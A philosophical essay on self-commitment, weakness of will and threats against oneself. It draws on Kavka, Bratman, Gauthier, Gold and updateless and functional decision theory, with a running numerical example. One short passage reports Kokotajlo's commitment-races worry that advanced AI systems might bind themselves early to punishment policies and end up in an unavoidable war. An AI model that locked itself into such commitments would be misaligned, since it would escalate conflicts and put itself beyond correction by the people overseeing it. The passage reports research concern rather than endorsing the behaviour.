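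In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper published by the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) agrees that prediction and decision differ. A tennis player who predicts that she will lose relies on evidence about her opponent. If she decides to lose, she relies on what she would gain by throwing the match. Evidence that she will lose, however strong, is not a decision to lose. But Hieronymi denies that a person has to ignore her predictions when she decides. The player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

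Even being certain of a decision in advance need not prevent someone from making it. Hieronymi imagines paying neuroscientists to put a chip in her brain that will make her decide to go for a walk at 7.30 every morning. Before 7.30 one day, she sees the dreary weather, thinks of her warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7.30 she still has to make the decision she predicted. She thinks that she might as well go, and goes.

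Hieronymi also describes people who predict that they will be strong, such as someone who agrees to testify against her employer partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold. Hieronymi argues that if people may rely on evidence of their own strength, relying on evidence of their own weakness cannot be a mistake merely because it involves predicting what they will do.

Hieronymi thinks the trouble in the unhappy cases is that a person expects to do something other than what she would have herself do. A good strategy, such as tying oneself to the mast or making a side bet to raise the stakes, can make the two match again. She disagrees with Marušić that the evidence concerns only difficulty. Procrastinate's problem is that he can't count on himself to write the review, which might otherwise be the easiest course of all.

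On this account, fining oneself is a reasonable response to a real defect. When all goes well, a person who thinks it best to do a task tomorrow just plans to do it. If she has to add a penalty, she is planning around her later self as she would around somebody else. Hieronymi calls this an ordinary kind of weakness of will. That seems a fairer description than Ziz's "blackmail", and it explains why even a successful threat against oneself can feel slightly humiliating.

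Marušić's advice suits people whose reasons will look the same when the time comes. A man who expects to still think he should quit smoking can reasonably respond to the statistics by trying harder. But the woman in the running example expects to weigh her reasons differently tomorrow. If she decides this evening to do the task, and her decision changes nothing else, she will still face the same −1 in the morning, so she would be unwise to book the taxi on the strength of that decision.

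People can also use a forecast of their own weakness as an excuse. The philosopher Stephen White, whose work Hieronymi discusses, imagines being on a strict diet for his cholesterol. He doubts he will keep to it long enough to do much good, so he sees little point in turning down the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. White thinks that nobody should treat his own expected failings as an opportunity. Hieronymi would say that a person choosing a second-best plan should still respect the reasons she would act on if she could rely on herself. Declining the review passes this test, because Procrastinate is protecting the editor from a broken promise. Eating the pizza fails it, because the only reason to eat it is the pleasure that the diet was supposed to outweigh.

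By the same test, the woman who faces a task every day can use her forecast to justify leaving a deposit with a friend or turning down a project she would abandon, but not to justify skipping today's task. She doesn't need the forecast to skip it, because on the day skipping is worth 1 more to her than doing the task, whatever she expects of her later selves.

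## Keeping to a plan without a threat

Eve lost the Garden because she decided afresh whether to eat each piece of apple. Defenders of plans think this was her mistake. They hold that adopting a good plan is itself a reason to carry it out, so someone who planned to stop after ten pieces could rationally do so, and the woman in the running example could do her task without the threat of a fine. If they are right, Andreou suggests, paying to penalize one's own later options may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same result.

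Andreou also points out that a commitment seems redundant if a person still prefers what she committed herself to, and that keeping it seems irrational if she now prefers something else.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, which a brain scanner will check. The money will be in his account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before he is due to drink, and he is then free to change his mind.

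If the man plans at midnight to take the money and leave the toxin, he doesn't intend to drink it. He would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. He knows this at midnight too, so he seems unable to form the intention, however hard he tries.

In the running example, the woman gets her 10 for doing the task, not for intending to do it. In the toxin puzzle, a person earns the million just by intending to drink the toxin, and actually drinking it would only make them ill. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit them. Their intentions depend on their reasons for acting, much as their beliefs depend on their evidence.

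The man could solve his problem by signing a contract that gave everything he owned to his least favourite political party unless he drank, but the billionaire's terms forbid outside incentives. Kavka adds that a promise to himself to drink might help the man if he were one of those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but he is not.

A threat against oneself resembles the toxin case. If the woman plans to burn some of her money whenever she skips the task, her intention to burn it deters her, but burning it would gain her nothing. If Kavka is right, she cannot form that intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019) explains in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about exactly what prevents it.

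### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational person can simply do what she planned. As Bermúdez explains, standard decision theory lets her consider only how she values her options at the moment of choice. A resolute chooser is also swayed by how she valued them when she made the plan, so she does not maximize expected utility in the usual sense.

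Suppose arranging a fine the evening before would cost the woman 0.5. If she arranges it, she will do the task, and her evening is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to her. If she is resolute, she will do the task without the fine and keep the 0.5. Even on the day, she might prefer this, since she does the task either way and avoids the cost of arranging the fine.

But once the evening has passed, she keeps the 0.5 whether or not she does the task. She saved that money by being the sort of person who would do the task, but doing it now is worth −1 and skipping it is worth 0. She is in the same position as the man who has the million in the bank and the toxin in front of him. In both cases a resolute chooser follows through, doing the task or drinking the toxin.

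According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this understates a person's agency when the time comes to act, as if she were a machine locked into its plan. Bermúdez adds that decision theorists have mostly debated whether resolute choice is rational and have said very little about how anyone manages it.

### Looking back from the end of the plan

Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, begins with the purpose of plans. People settle part of what they will do in advance and fill in the details later, which lets them organize their own lives and coordinate with others. They would lose much of this benefit if they abandoned a plan whenever their preferences shifted. But Bratman does not think they should carry out every plan no matter what.

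His solution is a no-regret condition. According to the MIT notes, it requires that the person would be glad at the plan's end if she stuck to her resolution, and would regret it if she didn't.

The woman's resolution to do the task meets the condition. The day after, she would have given up 6 to get a benefit of 10, and if she had skipped the task, she would wish she hadn't. The man's plan to drink the toxin does not meet it. While ill, he would know that he could have kept the million without drinking, and if he hadn't drunk the toxin, he would have nothing to regret. So he has no reason to drink, and if he foresees this, he can't form the intention and doesn't get the money.

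The condition gives sensible answers only if people looking back count the hardship they have already been through. Suppose the woman worked with a fever, so that the hardship of the task came to 12. If she ignored that hardship the next day, she would be glad of the 10 she gained and would seem to have been right to get out of bed. If she counts it in full, she is worse off by 2 and regrets working.

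She also has to predict how she will feel. Ziz came to think that her reluctance in graduate school had been right, so a resolution to finish her thesis would probably have failed the test. She could not have known that while she still thought the problem was akrasia. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Edward Hinchman offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and argues that self-trust is what matters. In his view, a person looking back judges how her intending self and her acting self were related.

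### Not reopening the question

Richard Holton uses the word "resolution" for an intention someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. According to the review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those inclinations. Someone with a strong will keeps her resolution by not reconsidering it when temptation comes.

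The woman who resolved in the evening to do her task expected to want to skip it. If she reconsiders on the day, she will compare −1 with 0 and skip, so she does better by her evening standards if she doesn't reconsider. The toxin case is different, because the man knew all along that drinking would be pointless once he had the money. Temptation hasn't distorted his judgement when he puts the vial down, so it is hard to call him weak-willed.

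| Approach | The task, on the day | The toxin, once the money is in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing afresh | Skips | Leaves it |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Does the task | Drinks it |
| Bratman's no-regret condition | Does the task | Leaves it |
| Holton's resolutions | Does the task, if she does not reconsider | Probably leaves it |

Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton both overlook a common kind of temptation. The academic in his example, who spent the morning on emails and his bibliography, never took back his decision to write, so refusing to reconsider it wouldn't have helped him. The decision didn't specify exactly what he had to do, and he gave in to temptation by interpreting it too loosely. Scott Alexander's tedious definition of studying was a sensible precaution against this.

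### Better off than with no plan at all

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) provides the most useful test for threats. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return, and she can tell whether he is sincere. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping her. If he considers only the future consequences of his choices, he can't sincerely promise to return the favour, so each harvests alone.

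Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating badly. People should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the promises it enables them to make. When a commitment comes due, a person should therefore ask whether keeping it will leave her better off than if she had never made it. Returning the help leaves the farmer better off than if he had harvested alone, so he returns it.

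This standard is lenient, because it doesn't require the commitment to have been the best one available. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that is worth that much to him, then realizes that the seller would have accepted $50. Gauthier thinks he should still pay, because nobody would trust a buyer who backed out whenever he could have struck a better bargain. But suppose a man promises to meet someone whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If little depends on the meeting, he may break his promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had promised nothing.

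Gauthier would drink the toxin, since he is better off rich and ill for a day than healthy without the money. He points out that people would let someone tie them to a couch all night and give them the toxin through a tube in the morning if that were the only way to get the million. Making up one's mind to drink it is less burdensome, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

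Threats are different. Suppose the neighbour's farm lies further along a shared lane, and she stops helping to maintain the part they both use, knowing that the farmer will need it anyway. He threatens to let the lane fall apart. If she ignores him, he can either carry out the threat and have no usable lane, or maintain it alone. He would have maintained it alone if he had made no threat, and he prefers that to having no usable lane. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he should not carry it out, and once he realizes this he can't sincerely threaten her.

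Assurances differ from threats because a person has to keep an assurance when it has worked, but carry out a threat when it has failed. The farmer who owes his neighbour a day's harvesting has already had her help, while a farmer whose threat has failed has gained nothing and has just learned that making it was a mistake.

### A penalty she must impose on herself

Suppose that the evening before, the woman in the running example resolves to burn money worth 3 to her if she skips the task. This meets Gauthier's definition of a threat. The loss of 3 outweighs the 1 she would gain by skipping, and carrying out the threat would hurt the person making it, who is also the person it is meant to deter.

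She skips the task anyway. Burning the money that evening would leave her at −3. If she had never made the threat, she would have skipped the task and kept the money, leaving her at 0. Burning it fails the test, so she keeps it. Her present bias makes no difference, because she has already skipped the task and is only deciding whether to lose the money now. She can foresee all this the evening before, so she cannot sincerely make the threat. Sceptics reach the same conclusion by backward induction, but Gauthier does so even though he believes that plans can bind.

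A plain resolution to do the task has a better chance of passing Gauthier's test, but whether it passes depends on how she values the task on the day. With her present bias, doing it is worth −1, and she would have skipped it for 0 if she had never resolved to do it, so the resolution fails. If she judges by her life as a whole, the task is worth 4 and the resolution passes, but then she would do the task without a resolution. This is Andreou's dilemma again. Gauthier's test does not settle which valuation is right, because he assumes only that a person aims for her life to go as well as possible and leaves open what that involves. A single resolution also brings her nothing in advance, unlike the farmer's promise.

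The resolution does better if tasks keep coming up. As with the file, suppose she expects two more after today's, together worth 4 to her now. Doing today's task as part of a policy of doing them all is then worth 3, compared with 0 if she had never adopted the policy, so it passes even with her present bias. The policy also makes a difference, because if she chose afresh, she would put off starting until the next task.

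Gauthier extends his test to policies for a related reason. He imagines a one in five chance that the farmer will end up with 0 instead of 8 if he returns his neighbour's help. Promising to return it still has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 for him, more than the 5 he gets from harvesting alone. But he would have to break the promise if he were unlucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so helping him has an expected value of only 8 for her. She refuses, because harvesting alone is worth 9 to her. If he makes and keeps such promises as a policy, the gains from the other promises can outweigh the loss from an unlucky one. The woman has no neighbour to persuade, so she can add an exception for days when she has a fever.

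A policy can also make it rational to carry out some threats. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, the woman could adopt a policy of burning 3 whenever she skips a task. Suppose she skips today's task because of a fever and expects the policy to get her through the next two.

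| What she is deciding whether to carry out | Carrying it out | Never having adopted the plan | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One resolution to do a task, with present bias | −1 | 0 | No |
| A policy of doing every task | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| One threat to burn 3, after a lapse | −3 | 0 | No |
| A policy of burning 3 after every lapse | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0 | Yes |
| A policy of burning 5 after every lapse | −5 + 4 = −1 | 0 | No |

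The last row is a small version of what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose more if carried out than the policy could ever gain. He thinks a rational person cannot sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely she is to have to carry it out. The limit would be higher for someone whose policy had already got many tasks done, because she could count those gains too.

So Gauthier does not rule out every threat against oneself. But the woman who burns 3 because of her policy is like a buyer who pays $100 for something he could have had for $50. A policy of doing every task except when ill would have been worth 4 to her that evening instead of 1. And if she can burn 3 to keep to a policy, she should need no threat to do an ordinary task that is worth only −1 to her on the day. Her threat would be useful only if she couldn't keep to her policy under temptation but could afterwards.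 For example, a man who can't refuse a drink at a party might reliably write a painful cheque the next morning.

### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule-worship" because they would follow a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good. A woman who does her task only because she planned to, even though she thinks she would do better to skip it, seems to worship her plan in the same way.

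In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman answers with a limited defence, which mostly concerns people who habitually don't reconsider their plans. If the habit generally serves them well, it can be rational to act on it without thinking, even on an occasion when thinking would have helped. The woman might have a habit of leaving her evening plans alone unless something unexpected happens, such as a fever. Bratman does not extend this defence to someone who has reconsidered, seen that another option is better and carried on regardless. Bratman (2017) later asks what it takes for people to govern themselves over time, and gives planning a central part in the answer.

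Holton's answer is similar. Temptation tends to change people's judgement about what is best as well as what they want. If the woman reopens neither question, she never concludes that skipping would be better, so she isn't acting against her own judgement. This is plausible for someone who laces up her running shoes without thinking, but less so for someone facing hours of tedious work, who will find it hard not to notice that she would rather be doing something else. If a friend rings and asks why she isn't coming out, she will have trouble answering without reopening the question.

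Parfit (2001) gives an example of how badly sticking to a disposition can turn out. A man learns to ignore threats because otherwise a woman who always carries out hers would make him her slave. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the man to ignore her and die, since he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Gauthier later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the person has reason to believe that acquiring it has made his life go better. The man has no reason to believe this when he is about to be blown up, so he can rationally give her the coconut.

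### The person as a team

The woman who has reopened the question may still be able to keep to her plan. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold proposes that she can reason as a member of a team made up of her own selves at different times. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning to explain cooperation between people. Someone who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", and then does her part in the best joint plan.

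Gold thinks that standard models leave out the person who lasts through time. In such a model, a woman crossing a two-lane street walks to the middle because she predicts that a later self will then want to walk the rest of the way, not because she has decided to cross the whole street.

In Gold's main example, Jo has two days before an exam and will pass only if she studies on both. Each day of study costs her 3, and passing is worth 10 to her later. For Jo as a whole, studying on both days is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, studying on one is worth −3, and resting on both is worth 0. On the first day, she doesn't know whether she will still think as a team on the second. If the probability is p, she should study when

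4p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. This fits the common experience that people won't start on a diet or a course of study unless they expect to keep going.

The example works only if Jo is more strongly tempted than the woman in the running example. With a β of 0.5, Jo would study on the second day after studying on the first, because −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2. She would foresee this and study on the first day too, because −3 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 0.5. She needs team reasoning only if her β is below 3/7.

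Gold also considers an exam in which each day of study raises Jo's result by 5, whatever she does on the other day. With a β of 0.5, she rests, because −3 + 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. If she valued all her days equally, she would study without needing to consider what her other selves would do. Gold therefore relies on the pass-or-fail version and suggests that people turn gradual goals into thresholds, as when a dieter sets out to lose a kilo. The single task in the running example has no threshold. If the woman identifies with her whole life, she does the task because it is worth 4, which is the same as setting β to 1.

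The proposal does help explain how resolutions work. If the woman remembers resolving to do the task, she also knows that she expected to dislike the idea by now. If she considers only how she feels today, she could treat this as a reason to ignore the resolution. But if she thinks of herself as one person over time, she shares the aims she had when she made it. Remembering the resolution may itself prompt her to think this way, and if she reconsiders, she can reach the same decision again.

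Gold acknowledges that decision theory doesn't require anyone to identify with her whole life rather than with the present moment, so it cannot show that the woman who skips is irrational. But Bartels and Urminsky (2011), whom Gold cites, changed how connected people felt to their later selves, and those who felt more connected became more patient.

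## Updateless choice as commitment without a threat

Gold proposes that the woman identify with her whole life. A family of theories that developed around LessWrong aims for the same result by having her choose a policy instead of a single act. A policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation of a given kind. She works out which policy is best and then does what it prescribes. She needs no fine, and unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't need to have adopted a plan beforehand.

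### Paying after a lost toss

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard test case. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tells a man that it has tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks him for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given him $10,000, but only if it had predicted that he would pay after tails. He will never meet Omega again, and paying will gain him nothing.

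After the toss, paying just loses him $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth 0. If the man had heard of the game in time, he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party unless he paid Omega. Nesov rules this out, because the man learns of the game only once the coin has landed. Nobody will punish him for refusing, and he has made no vow that he would be breaking.

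An updateless agent pays anyway. He knows that the coin landed tails, but he uses this only to look up which act his policy assigns to tails, not to choose the policy. The rationalist Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the man should refuse under two older theories. Under causal decision theory, he should judge an act only by what it would cause. Under evidential decision theory, he should choose the act that would be the best news, and once he has seen tails, paying is not good news about anything.

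One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* gave a more everyday example. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has only two tickets left, and while a man is out, his neighbour Bob buys him one for $100. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Paying Bob seems right, but other commenters pointed out that the man will go on living next door to him, and that Bob might have handed over the prize even to someone who would never have repaid him, neither of which is true of Omega's offer.

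A symmetrical variant is harder to dismiss. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. Someone who always pays is sure to gain $9,900, while someone who cares only about the toss that happened sees no return on his $100, refuses, and gains nothing either way.

### The same reasoning in two rooms

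*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her psychological twin, who both know that they reason in exactly the same way. They sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

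A causal decision theorist notes that she cannot affect her twin's choice and that defecting gains her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a procedure that she and her twin are both running, and she chooses the output that is best for her. She gets $1,000,000 if the procedure outputs cooperation, so she cooperates.

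Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other will show. If one calculator is less reliable, the link is weaker but doesn't disappear.

Other correlations give her no such influence. In one thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, yet giving up smoking would not remove the lesion. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking therefore smokes, although she cooperates with her twin.

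Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory has the same core idea, that people should choose as though they controlled the output of their reasoning wherever it occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares think agents who choose this way resist blackmail and do not need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

### One choice for a hundred days

A person's later selves are the obvious candidates for twins. *TDT for Humans*, a post in a series of self-improvement exercises, applies timeless decision theory to habits and recommends Zvi Mowshowitz's *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* (2011) as background. Mowshowitz used to stop at a pizza place on his way home from class to buy garlic knots. One day he asked himself whether he would go without them if, in exchange, he could have the full effect of never having bought them that same day. He clearly would, and he never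 bought a snack there again. He then set rules for his other meals. When tempted, he reminded himself that he would decide the same way next time, so he was deciding what he would always do.

The woman in the running example can reason like this if she faces the task on each of 100 days. On the first day, that day's task is worth −1 to her and each later task she will do is worth 2. Always skipping is worth 0. Always doing the task is worth

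−1 + 99 × 2 = 197

so she does it without a fine.

She would do slightly better by skipping only today's task and doing the other 99, which would be worth 198. When she treated her later choices as fixed, she decided to skip by making this kind of exception. But each later self could make the same exception for her own day, and if they all reason alike, either all of them will make it or none will.

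This differs from Ainslie's theory, in which she keeps her rule because a lapse would become part of her record. If she forgot every night what she had done that day, her later selves would never learn of a lapse, so she would have no reason to fear setting a bad precedent. The argument from shared reasoning would still apply, because each day she would do the same calculation and reach the same answer.

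Mowshowitz's question also avoids present bias. On any day after the first, someone who always does the task bears that day's 6 and enjoys the 10 from the day before. Both fall on the same day, so β discounts neither, and she is 4 better off. Someone just starting has no earlier task to benefit from, so the comparison gives her a fair idea of the policy's value but doesn't make her first day more pleasant.

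Mowshowitz's weight loss is weak evidence for the theory. He was using the method before he heard of timeless decision theory, and he thought he had unusually strong willpower about food and a liking for rules. He also cut out a meal a day and weighed himself daily. He acknowledged that most people who diet in similar ways fail.

### How alike the later selves must be

*TDT for Humans* gives three reasons why people's later selves are not copies of them. People want different things in different moods, and only their current mood influences a decision. They can also redraw the boundary around "situations like this one" whenever it suits them. Finally, each act changes the person a little, so someone slightly different makes the next choice. One commenter added that someone who stops to think about timeless decision theory over a plate of food is already in an unusual situation, because most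 people seldom decide consciously what to eat.

The argument does not need an exact copy. Suppose the probability that the woman does each of the 99 later tasks is higher by d if she concludes that she should do today's task. Doing today's task is then worth −1 + 198d to her, which is positive if d is above 1/198, or about half a percentage point. A weak connection between today's decision and the later ones is therefore enough in a long series, whereas with only one later task d would have to be above one half.

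But the connection between today's choice and tomorrow's has to come from her reasoning. If she skips the task because she is depressed this month, she will probably skip tomorrow's too, but forcing herself to work today may not lift the depression. Her low mood would be like the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, so a functional decision theorist would leave that part of the correlation out of d.

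So the woman's later selves must face similar reasons, weigh them in a similar way and act on the result. They need not share all her wishes. The twins each want the money for themselves, just as each of her selves would like the others to do the work. The argument works if she never knows which task is the last, because all days then look alike to her. A known last day would make the argument fail for that day and then for each earlier day in turn, as happened with the commitment file.

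*TDT for Humans* recommends that people use a weaker version, acting as if making a decision once brought them a tenth of the value of making the same decision indefinitely. By that rule, today's task is worth −1 + 0.1 × 198 = 18.8 to the woman. A commenter who was slow to form habits suggested one per cent instead, which makes the task worth only 0.98 to her.

These figures describe habit formation, though, not shared reasoning. The post assumes that going to the gym might take 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second, and none after the tenth. A causal decision theorist would count this effect too, because going to the gym causes it. Pollock (2012), in *Why New Year's Resolutions Have No Teeth*, separates the two arguments. Someone who skips a workout on 11 October to watch a quiz show strengthens a habit of skipping. Pollock also argues, more controversially, that this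 person is deciding to skip whenever they feel at least as disinclined to exercise as they do that evening. Even so, Pollock advises readers to sign up with Beeminder rather than rely on the theory to defeat procrastination.

Taking the theory too literally can also do harm. Another commenter on *TDT for Humans* warned that if every choice seems to settle all later ones, decisions become agonizing, and one missed gym session can set off a spiral of shame. The commenter thought that people prone to such spirals should first learn to see a missed session as only one missed session. For them, the theory brings back the threat it was supposed to replace, because a lapse again seems to ruin everything that follows.

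### Choosing from a point of view that knew less

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* asked why anyone would judge their policies by an old estimate when they have a better one. Part of the answer is that a policy can depend on new information. "Do the task unless I have a fever" is such a policy, and on the evening before, it looks better than doing the task regardless. The objection applies where following the best policy means acting against what someone now knows to be in their interest, as when the man pays Omega after losing the coin toss.

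The running example raises a different difficulty, because the woman's preferences shift overnight but she learns nothing. Setting aside what she has learned therefore cannot change her mind. To get her to do a single task, the theory would also have to make her set aside her present preferences and adopt the ones she had the evening before.

| Theory | Twin's dilemma | Omega's request after tails | 100 days that look alike | A single task |
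|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defects | Refuses | Skips | Skips |
| Timeless | Cooperates | Unclear | Works | Skips |
| Updateless about information only | Cooperates | Pays | Works | Skips |
| Updateless, with the evening's preferences | Cooperates | Pays | Works | Works |

(The table assumes that she has no record to protect and forms no habits.)

Much therefore depends on which moment counts as the start. If the 100 days are distinguishable, then on the evening before the first, doing every task is worth 200 to the woman and skipping only the first is worth 198. By morning, doing every task is worth 197 and skipping only the first is still worth 198. Under a theory that starts from the evening, she should begin work, but under one that starts afresh each morning, she may put it off every day. The idea of choosing a policy doesn't settle which theory is right. Defenders of updateless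 choice can say that she should choose as she would have before she was tempted, but that assumes the tempted self is the one to overrule.

Going back too far creates problems of its own, because the choice then depends on what she thought she might meet. Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a man chooses his policy before he knows which of the two he will meet, and No-mega has probability p, paying is better only if

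4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

which means when p is below about 33 per cent. Once Omega is standing in front of him, he knows that he has not met No-mega, but a strictly updateless agent still acts on the policy he would have chosen when he did not know.

### Committing too early

An agent that other people can predict has a reason to choose its policy as soon as possible. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

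Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will race to commit themselves before others do, and so will commit before they have thought enough. He thinks going updateless is like making many commitments at once. His main worry is about artificial intelligence. He imagines two advanced systems that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair demand differ slightly, and when they meet years later, they cannot back out of a war. He was not certain that this would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes justified more work on it.

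Kokotajlo also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. Things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. A few years before writing the post, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything at the time.

A person does not have to race her later selves to commit, since the earlier self always moves first. She can still be tempted to commit before she has thought enough, because she may no longer want to the next morning. Ziz kept adding commitments to her file until it stopped working. A compulsory waiting period before a commitment takes effect would reduce the danger of committing too soon. Rivals could withdraw after seeing each other's commitments, and so could someone who had committed to too much in a moment of enthusiasm.

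### Revising a policy without abandoning it

A waiting period does not help with a possibility that nobody thinks of until much later. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its policy even after it thinks of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned to the new possibility at "time 0", the moment from which it chose its policy, and then follows the policy that would have been best.

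Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly. He moves first, and she sees what he does. Her payoff is -10 if they crash, -1 if she swerves when he dares, and 0 if she dares when he swerves. A normal driver swerves if he predicts that she would dare whatever he does, so she adopts a policy of always daring. He then dares, and she realizes for the first time that he may be a crazy driver who dares whatever he predicts.

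If Alice is closed-minded, she dares and crashes. Suppose instead she is open-minded and decides that she should have given the crazy driver a probability of 1/2 from the start. Always daring would then have had an expected value of −5, while swerving when he dares would have had a value of −1, so she swerves. She swerves whenever she thinks the probability should have been above 1/10.

A normal driver who foresees that daring will make Alice think of the crazy driver and swerve can exploit this by daring on purpose. Macé and colleagues prove that no policy can in general both be optimal by the agent's revised judgement and rule out this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal policy and accept the risk.

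The woman in the running example faces a similar risk, because her later self can always come up with a consideration that her earlier self supposedly missed. She can partly protect herself by asking whether the consideration is really new. She knew the evening before that she would not feel like doing the task, so her reluctance gives her no reason to revise the policy. She would have a reason if she discovered that the task costs 11 instead of 6 and this possibility had never occurred to her.

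*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) gives another reason for an updateless agent to stay open to revision. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Viewed from before the toss, each payment still looks like part of a bet worth $4,950, so a strictly updateless agent keeps paying. After a year he has paid $5,200, though he knew from the beginning that he had lost the toss.

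Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, sees a general trade-off between letting later actions depend on later information and not doing so. An updateless agent isn't afraid of information, in his view. It has judged from its starting point whether letting itself respond would do more good than harm. Suppose that on the evening before a single task, the woman thinks there is a probability q that it will turn out to cost 20 instead of 6. If she leaves the decision until the day, she will skip in either case, which is worth 0. If she could bind herself to do the task regardless, this would be worth

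2 × (1 − q) − 5q

to her, which is positive if q is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. A policy of skipping only when the task costs 20 would be better still, if she could trust herself not to exaggerate the cost.

Open-mindedness changes this trade-off but does not remove it. The debate continued into 2026. In 2025, one LessWrong user dismissed commitment races as a technical problem that a superintelligence could easily solve. But in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had published *Open-minded updatelessness*, cited Kokotajlo's post in a research agenda on ways of bargaining that leave nobody worse off.

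### Choice or commitment

The philosopher William MacAskill devised an awkward case for functional decision theory. In one version, a woman who will never meet anyone again must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take her hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, which she can see and which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if he expected her to take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

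Under functional decision theory, she should take the left-hand box, even though she can already see the bomb in it. As a policy, taking that box almost always saves her hours of cleaning, because the predictor foresees the choice and leaves the box empty, and the chance of burning is negligible.

Some people sympathetic to these theories suggest that they are about commitment rather than choice. On this reading, it may well be irrational to take the bomb, but it was still sensible to become someone who would. People should make one general commitment, as early as they can, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. This leads to the same acts without requiring anyone to believe she can influence a prediction made long ago.

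The suggestion makes these theories easier to accept but less useful to someone facing temptation. If the woman with the bomb asks why she should keep her commitment now, the only answer is that making it changed her, perhaps so deeply that she can't bring herself to break it. People sometimes get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Whether such a commitment would hold when much more was at stake is a question for psychology. Sceptics about self-binding would also ask what had changed in her.

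The case of the 100 days depends less on an earlier commitment. The woman benefits from the tasks herself, and if her reasoning today settles what she will do on the other days, she has a reason to work that she can see today. Updateless choice is then a theory of choice for her, so long as the days are similar enough. She needs a commitment for a single task, where choosing for all such days gives her nothing extra.

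### Ziz's complaint about one kind of moment

*Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* quotes Ziz's complaint that binding oneself hands all one's power to act to "one kind of timeslice", meaning the person at one sort of moment. The complaint seems to apply to updateless choice too, since a policy chosen at time 0 governs everything afterwards, and it does apply to a closed-minded agent. If the woman chose her policy on an ambitious evening and never revises it, she will act on that evening's goals every later day, even when she cares about something else.

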